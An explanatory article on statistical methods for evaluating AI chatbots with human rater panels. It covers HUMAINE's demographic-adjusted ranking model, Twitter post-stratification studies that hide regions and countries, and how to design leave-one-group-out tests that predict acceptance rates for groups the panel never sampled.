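The Bradley–Terry formula has no place for ties, so HUMAINE uses an extension, the Bradley–Terry–Davidson model. If $\eta$ is the lead of AI model $i$ over AI model $j$ for a particular rater, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \qquad p_{\text{tie}} = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu$$

The parameter $\nu$ sets how often ties occur, and each of the five questions has its own. The lead has a part that is the same for everyone and a part that depends on the rater:

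$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(\Delta u_i - \Delta u_j), \qquad \Delta u_i = u_i^{\text{age}} + u_i^{\text{ethnicity}} + u_i^{\text{politics}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the baseline skill of AI model $i$, and the three $u$ terms are adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The factor $1/\sqrt{3}$ keeps the sum of the three adjustments on the same scale as a single adjustment.

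Suppose model A's baseline is 0.10 above model B's, and $\nu$ is 0.22. A rater whose adjustments are all zero prefers A with a probability of 50% and B with a probability of 41%, and otherwise calls a tie. Now suppose the age adjustment for raters over 55 is −0.15 for A and +0.15 for B. For a rater in that band, A's lead becomes 0.10 − 0.30/√3, or −0.07, and the probabilities become 42% for A and 48% for B. The numbers are invented, but a fairly small adjustment can reverse the order of two similar models in this way.

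The regression partially pools the adjustments through $\tau$. Each question has one $\tau$ for all the age adjustments, one for ethnicity and one for politics. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, a less technical account of the project, compares $\tau$ to a volume control. If preferences differ consistently by age, the $\tau$ for age grows and so do the age adjustments. If they don't, the age adjustments shrink towards zero. The regression estimates this $\tau$ from the age effects on all the AI models, which gives it much more information than three age bands alone would.

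Before using any ratings, the model also assumes that groups differ little, with an expected value of 1/12 (about 0.08) for $\tau$. At that value, a typical age effect would move an even contest between two AI models to about 53–47 among decided voters. With about 2,000 comparisons in each stratum, the data can easily outweigh this assumption, but it matters much more for a group with few or no ratings.

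The last step is the census weighting described earlier, which combines each AI model's baseline and adjustments into one score for the population.

#### Differences between groups

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The order of the other models varied with the judges' demographics, most of all with age. The average rank shift between age bands was 2.8 places, about twice the shift for politics or ethnicity.

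Magistral Medium, the Mistral model that fell from second place to tenth with age in Britain, also fell in the United States, from first among people under 35 to fifth among those 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose with age and was first among older raters in both countries. Older people also called a tie on the overall winner more often, in 12.5% of comparisons, compared with 9.7% for people under 35.

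Ranks can exaggerate these differences, since many of the lower-ranked models had almost the same score and a slight change in preference can move one of them several places. Still, Magistral's fall gives some idea of the error a missing group can cause. Magistral was among the models just behind the top two in the overall ranking. If HUMAINE had recruited nobody over 55, its regression would have placed Magistral at least that high for older Britons too, but they ranked it tenth.

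### What HUMAINE implies about people it did not sample

The equations give a prediction for any combination of age, ethnicity and politics, even one with no participants. HUMAINE had only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK. With none, it would still predict their preferences by adding the effect for Black Britons to the effect for Reform UK supporters. The equations omit any effect specific to the combination, although Petrova and colleagues find that such combinations account for between 7% and 50% of the variation in tie rates, depending on the country and the pair of characteristics.

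This is a reasonable way to fill a gap, because both effects come from thousands of comparisons by people who have one of the two characteristics. The data contain no such information about a country that nobody sampled.

HUMAINE's equations have no term for country. Nationality enters only through the strata, as when Republicans and Labour supporters get separate adjustments. Nigeria has neither party, and its ethnic groups are not those of the American or British census. When a rater's group on some characteristic is unknown, the equations set that adjustment to zero, so a Nigerian would get no adjustment for ethnicity or politics. An evaluator could borrow the age adjustments from the United States or Britain, but would have to assume that age has the same effect in Nigeria. Without those adjustments, the estimate for Nigerians is just each AI model's baseline skill $\theta$, its average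 standing among the American and British groups in the panel.

The margin of error would also be misleading. The comparisons from 23,404 people determine the baselines quite precisely, and without a $\tau$ for countries in the equations, the range would not widen to allow for Nigerians having different preferences. The 95.6% probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best model applies to the American and British populations. Two countries are not enough to estimate a $\tau$ for countries, so if the analyst added one, the width of the range would depend almost entirely on their starting assumption.

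### The leaderboard in 2026

Petrova and colleagues tested AI models from 2025, and most of the leaders have since changed. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers the run through June 2026, with 51 AI models and 23,707 people. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks first, followed by two other Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has dropped to fifth.

The June figures still cover only participants in the United States and Britain, although Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals*, the leaderboard's public page, mentions a wider pool that includes people from Asia-Pacific, the Middle East and North Africa. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the United States on average, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models rank three to four places higher in Britain. Both countries are rich and mostly English-speaking, so these differences are a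 poor guide to how much rankings might differ in a country unlike either of them.

A missing group can matter even when demographics explain little of the variation between individuals. Prolific reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the differences in how individuals judge, including what they weigh and how readily they commit to a winner. The proportion is almost the same in the worked example above. With $\tau$ at 0.05 and $\sigma^2$ at 0.21, group membership accounts for 0.0025 / 0.2125, or 1.2%, of the variance in individual verdicts, yet the acceptance rate in an unsampled group could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 80%. Averaging over a group largely cancels individual differences but preserves a small tilt that the whole group shares. Prolific explains its own results in much the same way, saying that a slight tilt per person is enough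 to move an AI model several places among closely matched competitors.

Neither Petrova and colleagues nor Prolific reports a test that hides a whole group. Prolific came closest by trying to predict from a conversation which of the two AI models a person would choose. The predictions were right about 66% of the time, and they were just as accurate for people whose choices the researchers had kept out of the training data. But those people came from the same two countries and the same kinds of groups as everyone else. Hiding every rater over 55 and predicting their ranking from the younger raters would be a harder test. Petrova and colleagues have released the ratings, so other researchers could try it.

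## How hiding regions and countries tested a correction for Twitter data

Social-media researchers have already run the kind of test that HUMAINE lacks. Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data*, built a correction for the unrepresentative mix of people on Twitter, then hid parts of Europe from it to see how well it coped. (The lead author is Zijian Wang, not the Wang of the Xbox poll.)

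The task was to predict how many people live in a region from its Twitter users, rather than to predict their opinions. Twitter isn't needed for this where there is a recent census, but the census provides a correct answer to check each region's prediction against. AI evaluators have no comparable census of ratings to check their estimates against.

### Sorting the users

The researchers took a random tenth of all tweets from September 2015 to January 2016 and kept the 3.2 million users they could place in a European region. They had census figures for 30 countries, 26 of them in the European Union. Most of the regions are about the size of a local district. *Demographic inference and corrections for non-representativeness when working with multilingual social media data* (Flöck, 2020), a co-author's account of the work, gives their number as 1,101.

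Twitter profiles rarely give age or gender, so Wang and colleagues trained a neural network called M3 to infer both from a user's names, short biography and profile picture. It works in 32 languages. It sorts people by two genders and four age bands into eight groups, or strata, such as men aged 30 to 39.

M3 predicts gender much better than age. On profiles labelled by people, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.92 for gender but 0.43 for age, compared with 0.21 for random guessing. The correction can compensate for mistakes that M3 makes everywhere. For example, if M3 always misclassifies some people in their forties as being in their thirties, the rates learned for those two age bands will adjust. But the age score varied by language, from 0.28 for Bosnian to 0.73 for Slovenian and Welsh, so some of the apparent differences between countries may come from M3's errors rather than from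 who uses Twitter.

### Two models of who joins

The correction depends on the inclusion probability, the chance that a person of a given age and gender is on the platform:

$$\pi(a,g) = \frac{M(a,g)}{N(a,g)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of Twitter users of age $a$ and gender $g$ in the data, and $N$ is the number of such people in the population. If a region has 10,000 men in their thirties and 200 of them are in the data, the inclusion probability is 2% and each of these users stands for 50 people. The post-stratification weight is this 50 multiplied by a factor that is the same for everyone. Wang and colleagues learn the weights in places where they have the census figures, then apply them in a place whose figures they have hidden.

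Their **homogeneous model** assumes that the inclusion probability for each stratum is the same in every region of a country. The population of region $i$ is then

$$N^i = \sum_a \sum_g \frac{M^i(a,g)}{\pi(a,g)}$$

A regression of regional populations on the eight Twitter counts estimates the values of $1/\pi$ and needs only the total population of each region. But it makes the strong assumption that men in their thirties, for example, are as likely to use Twitter in a remote farming district as in the capital.

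The **inhomogeneous model** lets the probability vary between regions, but only in a particular way:

$$\pi^i(a,g) = f_1(a)\, f_2(g)\, M^i(a,g)^{\nu}$$

The factors $f_1$ and $f_2$ depend on age and gender, and the exponent $\nu$ allows people to be more likely to use Twitter where there are already many users like them. Substituting this into the definition of $\pi$ and taking logarithms gives an equation that a regression can fit:

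$$\log N^i(a,g) = c_a + c_g + (1-\nu)\log M^i(a,g)$$

The constants $c_a$ and $c_g$ are the negative logarithms of the age and gender factors. If $\nu$ were 0.5, a region with four times as many users in a stratum would have only twice as many people in that stratum. If $\nu$ were zero, the inclusion probability would again be the same in every region. Fitting this model requires the census count for every stratum in every training region. The model has one factor for women and one for people in their thirties, but no separate factor for women in their thirties. HUMAINE similarly adds up separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics.

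Both models are multilevel, with coefficients that can differ by country. In the published code, *twitter poststratification*, even the baseline that ignores age and gender includes country terms. A country where few people use Twitter therefore gets its own, lower inclusion probabilities, but the regression can estimate them only from census figures for regions in that country.

### Hiding one region

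In the first test, the researchers removed one region's census figures, fitted the model to all the other regions, and used the hidden region's Twitter counts to predict its population. They repeated this for every region and averaged the percentage errors:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_i \frac{|\hat{N}_i - N_i|}{N_i}$$

MAPE stands for mean absolute percentage error. For a region of 300,000 people, a prediction of 400,000 is an error of 33%.

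| Information in the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Total Twitter users | 88% |
| Twitter users by age alone or gender alone | About 60% |
| Twitter users by age and gender jointly | 54% |
| Joint Twitter counts and joint census counts, in logarithms | 33% |

Knowing who the users are clearly helps. The last step, from 54% to 33%, is harder to interpret because it combines more detailed census data with a change to logarithms, and Wang and colleagues warn that they cannot separate the two effects. The change to logarithms could have reduced the error by itself. A regression on raw counts mainly fits large regions, where a modest percentage error means many people, whereas a regression on logarithms penalizes proportional errors, which is closer to what MAPE measures.

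The errors also varied widely between regions. Many regions had errors below 10%, but a few large errors raised the average to 33%. The errors did not correlate significantly with a region's area or income.

### Hiding a stratum or a whole country

Wang and colleagues then varied what they hid from the best of these models. Hiding a stratum added little to the error, but hiding all the regions of a country raised it to 81%.

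| Hidden census figures | What the model could still learn from | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| One age-gender stratum | Other strata in the same region, and other regions | Little affected |
| One region | Other regions in the same country | 33% |
| One country | Other countries only | 81% |

They write that the error "nearly doubles" when they hide a country, but 81% is almost two and a half times 33%. "Nearly doubles" would fit only a starting error of a little over 40%. Their chart of the three tests has no printed values that would explain the wording.

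A possible explanation is that the scripts compute error differently. The script for regions, *debias_twitter_leave_one_region_CV.R*, adds up the eight predicted counts before computing the error, so an overestimate for one stratum can cancel an underestimate for another. The script for strata, *debias_twitter_leave_one_stratum_CV.R*, scores each count separately, so errors cannot cancel and the resulting figure could be higher. "Nearly doubles" may refer to the stratum result, but the published numbers do not confirm this. For regions and countries, the comparison to use is 33% against 81%.

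The stratum test may also have been easier than described. Wang and colleagues describe hiding a stratum in all regions at once, but the script removes it from one region at a time. To predict the number of women in their thirties in one French district, the model could use the other seven strata in that district and women in their thirties everywhere else in France. Even if the stratum were missing from every region, the model could combine what it had learned from women of other ages and from men in their thirties.

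When a whole country is hidden, the model has to use inclusion probabilities typical of the other countries, just as a multilevel model uses the overall average for a group with no raters. Suppose the typical inclusion probability is 1%, but in one hidden country it is 0.5%. A region there with a million people has 5,000 users in the data, so the model predicts a population of 500,000, which is 50% too low. In another hidden country the probability is 2%, so a region of the same size has 20,000 users and the model predicts two million, which is 100% too high. The average error is 75%, close to the 81% in the real test. Countries therefore need to differ from the typical rate by a factor of only about two, in either direction, to produce errors of this size.

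The errors for all the regions in such a country go in the same direction, so collecting more tweets would not help, but census figures from a few of the regions would, because they would reveal the country's own rate. Wang and colleagues also conclude that a model's training data should include at least some regions of a country.

The same model therefore looks good or bad depending on what the researchers hide. At 81%, it barely beats the baseline that ignores age and gender but has seen the country's other regions. For an AI panel drawn from the United States and Britain, predicting hidden age bands well would resemble the stratum test. It would provide some evidence about an age band the panel lacks in those two countries, but very little about Nigeria.

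Predicting ratings from a country that was never sampled is even harder in one respect. Wang and colleagues hid only the census figures, so their model still had data on Twitter users in the hidden country, whereas a panel with no Nigerian raters has no comparable data from Nigeria.

### Better information about the hidden country

Hiding a country doesn't always lead to failure. *Mapping subnational gender gaps in internet and mobile adoption using social media* (Breen, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many women and men use the internet or own a mobile phone in each region of 117 low- and middle-income countries. It combined counts of Facebook users with satellite data and development indicators. Household surveys were available to check the estimates for 525 regions in 33 of the countries.

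Breen and colleagues ran the usual test, which hides a random tenth of the regions and leaves other regions from the same countries in the training data. They also hid one country at a time, because more than 80 of their countries had no regional survey figures. When they hid a whole country, the predictions were off by 7 to 10 percentage points on average and explained 65% to 75% of the variation between regions.

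Their measure of error differs from that of Wang and colleagues, so the two results cannot be compared directly. Still, the performance is respectable, and the development indicators plausibly helped by providing information about the hidden country itself. They serve the same purpose as the group-level predictors in a multilevel model.

The predictions were less successful for the ratio of women's use to men's, explaining just under half of the variation. Breen and colleagues suggest that the survey figures for this ratio are noisier and that the ratio partly reflects social norms, which are hard to measure. An AI evaluator will probably have a similar problem, since income and education may not predict much about which replies people like.

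A map of internet use is still useful with an error of 7 to 10 points, because use varies so much between places. In 2018, 55% of women in the Nigerian state of Lagos had been online in the past year, compared with less than 1% in the state of Kebbi. The same error would be too large for a panel in which acceptance rates typically differ between groups by 5 points, as in the earlier example.

### Hiding American states and census divisions

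In *Comparing Methods for Creating a National Random Sample of Twitter Users*, Alizadeh, Zare and colleagues (2024) applied the same models to the United States. They compared four ways of collecting users: taking a live 1% stream of all tweets, searching small map squares that covered the country, searching for tweets from the United States, and limiting that search to English. They drew 10,000 users from each, hid one state at a time and predicted its population.

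| Source of the users | No demographics | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% stream | 27% | 25% | 21% |
| Map squares | 33% | 27% | 26% |
| Country search | 39% | 30% | 25% |
| English-language search | 45% | 41% | 31% |

Age and gender helped here as well, and age helped more than gender. How users were collected mattered about as much as the correction. The 1% stream with no demographics had a lower error than the English-language sample with age included.

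These errors are well below those of the same kind of models in Europe, but American states are much larger than European districts. The states also all belong to one country, so the models were never tested on a country whose rate of Twitter use was missing from their training data.

Alizadeh and colleagues also grouped the states into the US Census Bureau's nine divisions and hid one division at a time. The errors fell by nearly half for all four samples. This seems to contradict the European result, since hiding a larger area improved the predictions. The researchers infer that knowing how Twitter use differs between divisions matters more than knowing how it differs between states.

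A simpler explanation is that they changed what the model had to predict, from the population of a state in the first test to the population of a whole division in the second. If the model overestimates one state of five million people by 25% and underestimates its neighbour of the same size by 25%, the average error for the two states is 25%, but the error for their combined population is zero. Divisions also had more complete data. With 10,000 users spread over 50 states and eight strata, there were only about 25 users per stratum in each state. In every sample, at least seven states had an empty stratum, but no division did.

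To find out whether a hidden division is harder to predict than a hidden state, the researchers would have to hide a division and still predict each of its states separately. An AI evaluator who compares hidden cities with hidden countries also needs to score the same quantity in both tests.

### Right numbers, unusual people

The 1% stream gave the best population estimates, but its users tweeted unusually often. They averaged 5.8 tweets a day, compared with 3.0 to 3.6 in the other samples, because a random selection of tweets is more likely to include people who tweet often. A sample can therefore estimate population sizes well even if its members behave unusually.

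Flöck says in a footnote that reweighting cannot correct for such differences, which probably also explain the bias that remained in the Pew Research Center's weighted online panels. MRP has the same limitation. When Cerina uses MRP to fill incomplete cells in a poll of social-media users, he assumes ignorability, which here means that people who share the characteristics in the model would give similar answers whether or not they were in the sample.

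A census of ages and genders cannot check that assumption. Giorgi and colleagues came closer by checking weighted Twitter data against figures for health and life satisfaction. For an AI panel, the corresponding check uses the hidden group's own ratings.

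## Setting up a leave-one-group-out test for AI raters

An AI evaluator can run the same kind of test by hiding ratings instead of census figures. The steps below adapt a workflow for ecologists from *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017). Ecologists often have to predict where a species lives in places nobody has surveyed.

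1. State the claim and name the missing group. "Adults in Nigeria would accept 70% of this chatbot's replies" is specific enough to test, but "the chatbot works well worldwide" is not.
2. Choose which sampled groups to hide. Each should differ from the remaining raters about as much as the missing group differs from the panel.
3. Hide one group. Remove its ratings from everything that feeds the prediction, including the tuning of the model and the calculation of weights.
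4. Predict the hidden group's average, using only the kinds of information available for the missing group, such as census figures.
5. Weight the hidden group's ratings to match its own population, and compare their average with the prediction.
6. Put the group back and repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next one. Report every group's error separately, including whether the prediction was too high or too low.
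7. Refit the method to all the groups and predict the missing one.

The final prediction uses slightly more data than any of the test predictions, so Roberts and colleagues expect it to do a little better, provided the tests resemble the real task.

### An example with six countries

Suppose a panel covers six countries and the evaluator wants to predict the acceptance rate in a seventh. The rates below are invented, and each country has enough raters that its measured rate equals its true rate. The simplest method predicts each country's rate from the mean of the other five.

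| Country | True acceptance rate | Prediction from the other five | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 69.6% | 2.4 too low |
| B | 70% | 70.0% | 0 |
| C | 68% | 70.4% | 2.4 too high |
| D | 74% | 69.2% | 4.8 too low |
| E | 66% | 70.8% | 4.8 too high |
| F | 70% | 70.0% | 0 |

The errors average 2.4 points. For the seventh country, the method predicts the mean of all six, which is 70%.

Each error is 1.2 times the country's distance from 70%, so the method does worst on the countries least like the others. The errors for D and E are twice the average. Someone with reason to think the seventh country is unusual needs to see those two errors, which is why the sixth step includes a separate figure for every group.

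### Why random cross-validation looks better

Most tests of prediction methods use random cross-validation. The evaluator randomly splits the raters into, say, five equal parts, called folds, then hides one fold at a time and predicts it from the other four. Each fold contains about a fifth of each country's raters, so hiding one leaves about four-fifths of country D's raters in the data, and a model with country effects correctly predicts 74%.

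| What the evaluator hides | Prediction for each country | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the raters | Average of its remaining raters | 0 |
| A random fifth of the raters | Average of all remaining raters | 2.0 points |
| The whole country | Average of the other five countries | 2.4 points |

The method in the second row predicts 70% for every country. It appears more accurate than the method in the third row only because the average it uses to predict country D includes D's own raters.

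Random cross-validation shows how well the panel predicts other people in the same six countries, and Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that it can estimate that error fairly. But the panel has no raters in the seventh country, so the first method cannot make a prediction there. In a real panel, recruiting more people in the six countries would reduce the sampling noise in all three tests, but the error in the third row would never fall below 2.4.

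Repeating the shuffle doesn't help either, because repetition makes the result steadier without changing what it measures (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026, *Model validation in machine learning*). A hundred random splits of the six-country panel would give a very stable estimate for people like those already on the panel, not for the group we want to know about.

### Choosing what to hide

Wang and colleagues got very different errors depending on whether they hid a stratum, a region or a whole country, so the evaluator needs a rule for choosing what to hide. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), a guide to mapping software, describes one based on distance. The software measures how far the places on the map are from the nearest sampled place, then arranges the folds so that hidden places are about that far from the nearest place left in the data.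 In the guide's South American example, random folds gave much better scores than these folds because the model could copy from a close neighbour of each hidden place.

For countries, the evaluator can replace miles with differences in characteristics that might affect ratings. Suppose the share of adults who use chatbots is 60% in country A, 58% in D, 55% in B, 52% in F, 35% in C and 32% in E. In the missing country it is 15%, 17 points below the nearest sampled country. If the evaluator hides one country at a time, the nearest remaining country is never more than 3 points away, so all six tests are too easy. Hiding C and E together leaves them 17 and 20 points from the nearest remaining country, much closer to the real task.

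The choice can greatly change how good a method looks. The table compares the plain average of the remaining countries with a straight line fitted to chatbot use and acceptance.

| Average error for C and E | Plain average | Line based on chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden one at a time | 3.6 points | 1.3 points |
| Hidden together | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |

When the evaluator hides only C, the line is still fitted to data from E, a similar country, and vice versa. When the evaluator hides both, the line extrapolates from four countries with high chatbot use and predicts rates 4 to 5 points too low. Hiding one country at a time would lead the evaluator to trust the line, but hiding both gives no reason to prefer it for a country with even lower use.

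Hiding too much is also a mistake. If chatbot use in the missing country were 54%, close to B and F, hiding C and E together would give a poor estimate of the error there, probably one that is too high. Roberts and colleagues advise making the hidden blocks no larger than the task requires. They also observe that when the goal is to predict something unlike the existing data, sometimes only one hidden block resembles that task, and its error can then be more informative than the average over all blocks. In the example, the evaluator would look mainly at the test that hides C and E.

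An evaluator who doesn't know how different the missing group is can hide increasingly large clusters, such as one country, then a region, then a continent. Roberts and colleagues suggest plotting error against distance to find a "forecast horizon", beyond which the predictions are too poor to use.

Even well-matched tests tend to underestimate error. *Re-entering Thirty Years of Spatial Prediction Contests and Designing the Next* (2026) describes a contest to fill in the gaps that clouds leave in satellite data. Errors on folds that imitated those gaps were still a median of 21% below the errors on the real test. A team that chose its method by cross-validation would have finished third.

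#### Cells and whole groups

When a panel is sorted into cells, the evaluator can leave out either one cell, such as women over 55 with a degree, or one level of a characteristic, such as everyone over 55. Kennedy, Vehtari and Gelman (2023) draw this distinction in *Model validation for aggregate inferences in out-of-sample prediction*. Leaving out a cell is the easier test, because an MRP model can still estimate the effect of being over 55 from the other raters over 55. To test how well the model would predict ratings for an age band missing from the panel, the evaluator has to leave out a whole band that is present.

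Kennedy and colleagues rely mainly on the cell test to compare models for estimating a population average. In their simulations, it ranked the models correctly but considerably underestimated their errors. So it can help an evaluator choose between two models, but its error estimate shouldn't be used as the error figure in the final report.

#### Panels with few or unequal groups

Panels sometimes have few groups to choose from when deciding which to hold out. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for training models on the values of different countries, was meant to have human evaluators in five countries. Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so evaluators were recruited only in India, Brazil and Japan. A leave-one-country-out test would produce three errors, each for a prediction based on the other two countries. None of the three countries is in Africa, so holding out any of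 them would not closely imitate predicting Zimbabwe. The evaluators also judged which reply was more typical of their country's values, not which they preferred, so the test could not support a claim about preferences.

The size of the hidden group also affects the measured error. *A Large Open Multi-Energy Corpus of Soil Compaction Tests, with Machine-Learning Baselines* (2026) hides each of six data sources in turn. Hiding the largest source leaves 878 records for training, while hiding one of the others leaves as many as 2,847. An AI panel with a third of its raters in the United States has a milder version of this problem. Its error for the United States will reflect both how much American raters differ from the others and how much of the panel was removed.

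### Removing every trace of the hidden group

Leakage occurs when information about the hidden group reaches the method that is supposed to predict it. Deleting the group's ratings closes the obvious route, but there are others:

- **The overall average.** If the evaluator of the six-country panel calculates the 70% average before hiding anything and uses it as the prediction, the error falls from 2.4 points to 2.0.
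- **The choice of predictors.** An evaluator may include chatbot use because it tracks acceptance across all six countries. Each hidden country has then helped to choose the formula that predicts it.
- **The weights.** If the evaluator rakes the whole panel first, the weights of the remaining raters depend partly on who was in the hidden group.
- **The groups themselves.** Merging countries because their ratings look similar lets the ratings decide what counts as a group. *svylearn* (2026), a software package for survey data, keeps outcomes out of the assignment of folds for this sort of reason.

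Leakage through tuning is perhaps the easiest kind to overlook. If the evaluator tries ten settings of a model and reports the lowest leave-one-country-out error, that figure is too optimistic because the evaluator used the hidden countries to choose the setting. Baygin and colleagues recommend a nested test. With six countries, the evaluator hides country A, chooses a setting by hiding each of the other five in turn, and only then predicts A. Repeating this for every country with ten settings takes 6 × (5 × 10 + 1), or 306, model fits.

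Using random folds for the inner step would bring back the earlier problem. Roberts and colleagues simulated body sizes for 50 related species and tried to recover the equation that had produced them. Random cross-validation was among the methods that chose the right form of equation in only 12% to 18% of runs. The wrong choices were usually too complex. Folds that kept closely related species together did much better.

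To hide people aged 55 and over in the ratings released by Petrova and colleagues, an evaluator would have to drop every rater of that age, including those who also count towards an ethnic or political stratum. The evaluator would also have to refit the baseline scores, the tie rates, the group adjustments and their $\tau$ values without those raters.

### What the prediction may use

The prediction should use only facts the evaluator could also obtain for the missing group, which would normally include census data and published surveys of chatbot use. It should not use the hidden raters' answers to a questionnaire about their own chatbot use, because nobody in the missing group has filled it in.

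A multilevel model also needs a value for the hidden group's own effect, which it can no longer estimate. In *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates*, Ferres and Gauvin (2026) used phone records to estimate how far people in Santiago, Chile, travel, and hid about a fifth of the city's 47 municipalities at a time. They drew many possible values for each hidden municipality's effect from the distribution of effects, rather than setting it to zero. This widens the range of predictions to allow for an unusual municipality.

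The range must also allow for noise in the measured averages. In the main test, Ferres and Gauvin's 94% ranges did not account for variation between individuals within a cell and contained the measured cell average only 43% of the time. In a separate check on five hidden municipalities, ranges built to cover the measured values contained 91% of them.

### Raters who take part more than once

Suppose 500 people each rate 20 replies. If the evaluator shuffles the 10,000 ratings into five folds, the model trains on about 16 of each person's ratings before predicting the rest. It can learn that a particular person is hard to please, which doesn't help it predict how new people will rate. Baygin and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, in which 600 brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent cases for a claim about new patients.

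Hiding a whole country usually keeps each person's ratings together, but hiding a language may split them, since a bilingual rater can vote in both French and Portuguese. Hiding an age band can also split them if someone turns 55 between two rounds. In such cases the evaluator should remove all the ratings of anyone who belongs to the hidden group.

Roberts and colleagues show the effect with 43 satellite-tracked elk in Alberta. Their model of where elk go seemed outstanding when they split the positions at random, but its performance was clearly worse and much more variable when they kept all of each elk's positions in the same fold. Keeping elk with overlapping home ranges together as well made no further difference, so they concluded that individual elk were independent enough.

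An evaluator can use the same comparison to choose between hiding countries and hiding clusters of countries. If the error for Brazil is about the same whether or not its neighbours are also hidden, hiding Brazil alone is probably enough. If the error rises when the neighbours are hidden, their data was lowering the error in the test that hid only Brazil.

### New prompts and comparisons between models

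Raters in different countries often judge the same replies, so a model can learn from five countries that a particular reply is unpopular and correctly predict that the sixth will dislike it too. That is legitimate if the claim is only about those replies, but to test how well the model predicts a missing country's judgments of future replies, the evaluator has to hold out prompts as well as people.

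Suppose equal numbers of people in six countries each rate the replies to the same 100 prompts. The evaluator hides one country and 20 prompts, fits the model to the other five countries' ratings on the other 80 prompts, and tests it on the hidden country's ratings for the hidden 20. The model learns from two-thirds of the ratings, and the test uses one-thirtieth. The remaining 30% involve either the hidden country or the hidden prompts, but not both, so the evaluator has to leave them out of that round.

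When raters write their own prompts, a country's average rating may be low because its people ask harder questions or because they are harder to please. Using the same prompts in every country would separate the two explanations, but it would not suit claims about ordinary use, where people in different countries ask different things.

The evaluator must also decide whether to predict each AI model's score or the difference between two models' scores. For example, if 70% of raters in the other countries accept model A's replies and 64% accept model B's, the predicted difference for a hidden country is a 6-point lead for A.

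| Hidden country | Accept A | Accept B | Errors in the two scores | Error in A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict about both models | 62% | 57% | 8 and 7 points | 1 point |
| Prefers the other model | 66% | 68% | 4 and 4 points | 8 points |

The results in the first country would undermine a claim about acceptance but not one about which model people prefer. In the second country, both scores are closer to the predictions, but the predicted winner is wrong. A developer choosing between two models should therefore directly test predictions of the difference between their scores, since small errors in the scores don't guarantee a small error in the difference.

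### Comparing the averages

A hidden group's raters may be a skewed sample of that group. Suppose that in a hidden country, 76% of adults under 35 accept the replies, compared with 62% of older adults. Adults under 35 make up 75% of the raters but only 40% of the adult population. The raw average is 72.5%, and the average weighted to the population is 67.6%. A prediction of 70% is therefore 2.5 points below the raw average but 2.4 points above the weighted one, which is the correct comparison because the claim is about the population. The prediction must also weight each age band by its share of the hidden country's adult population, taken from the census. Weighting usually raises the noise floor, the error that even a perfect prediction would show.

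The evaluator should measure the error in each group's average, rather than in the prediction for each rater. Kennedy and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people whose true values are both 0. One model predicts 0 and 1 for them, and another predicts −2 and 2. The first model is much better for individuals, with an average squared error of 0.5 compared with 4. But it predicts an average of 0.5 for the pair, while the second model predicts the correct average of 0 because its errors cancel.

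Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) found in *Using leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO)…* that scores based on leaving out one person at a time identified the best and worst MRP models for estimating a population average, but ranked the others in the wrong order. The best model also varied from one subgroup to another.

Scoring individuals can also make hiding whole groups seem unnecessary. *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?* (Karim and Hossain, 2026) compared random folds with folds made of whole sampling clusters in three American health surveys. It measured how well each model ranked people by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores from the two kinds of folds never differed by more than 0.004. In these surveys, differences between clusters accounted for only 0.2% to 1.2% of the variation in the outcomes. In simulations, random folds noticeably overstated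 performance only when the model's predictions differed much more between clusters.

The six-country panel falls within the same range, since country accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in individual verdicts. When the model is given the hidden person's country, its average squared error per verdict is 0.2093. Hiding the country raises that error by only about half a percent, to 0.2103, but it raises the average error in a country's acceptance rate from zero to 2.4 points.

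## Judging whether the held-out error is small

In the six-country example, the held-out errors averaged 2.4 points. The example assumed that each country had enough raters to measure its acceptance rate exactly. With only 100 raters per country, even a method that predicted every true rate perfectly would have had an average error of about 3.7 points.

### The noise floor

If a hidden group has $n$ raters and a true acceptance rate of $p$, its measured rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 100 raters and a rate of 70%, that is 4.6 percentage points. This is the noise floor, the typical error you would see even if the prediction matched the true rate exactly.

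| Raters in the hidden group | Noise floor at 70% acceptance |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points |
| 400 | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 2,100 | 1.0 point |

In the earlier example of a hidden country whose raters were mostly under 35, weighting reduces the effective sample size from 100 raters to about 60, which raises the floor to about 6 points.

The evaluator can remove the noise from the average squared error. Let $\theta$ be the hidden group's true average, $\bar{y}$ its measured average and $\hat{\theta}$ the prediction. Then

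$$E\left[(\hat{\theta} - \bar{y})^2\right] = E\left[(\hat{\theta} - \theta)^2\right] + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The observed squared error is the true squared error plus the sampling variance. The two add up because the prediction doesn't use the hidden raters' ratings, so it doesn't depend on which raters happened to be sampled. If some of their ratings leak into the prediction, the formula no longer holds.

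Suppose each of the six countries has 100 raters. The average squared error should then be about 35 squared percentage points, or a typical error of 5.9 points. Sampling variance in the hidden country's rate accounts for 21 of the 35 (4.6²). The remaining 14 corresponds to a true error of just under 4 points. About 10 of that 14 comes from real differences between the countries, and 4 comes from noise in the other five countries' rates, which make up the prediction.

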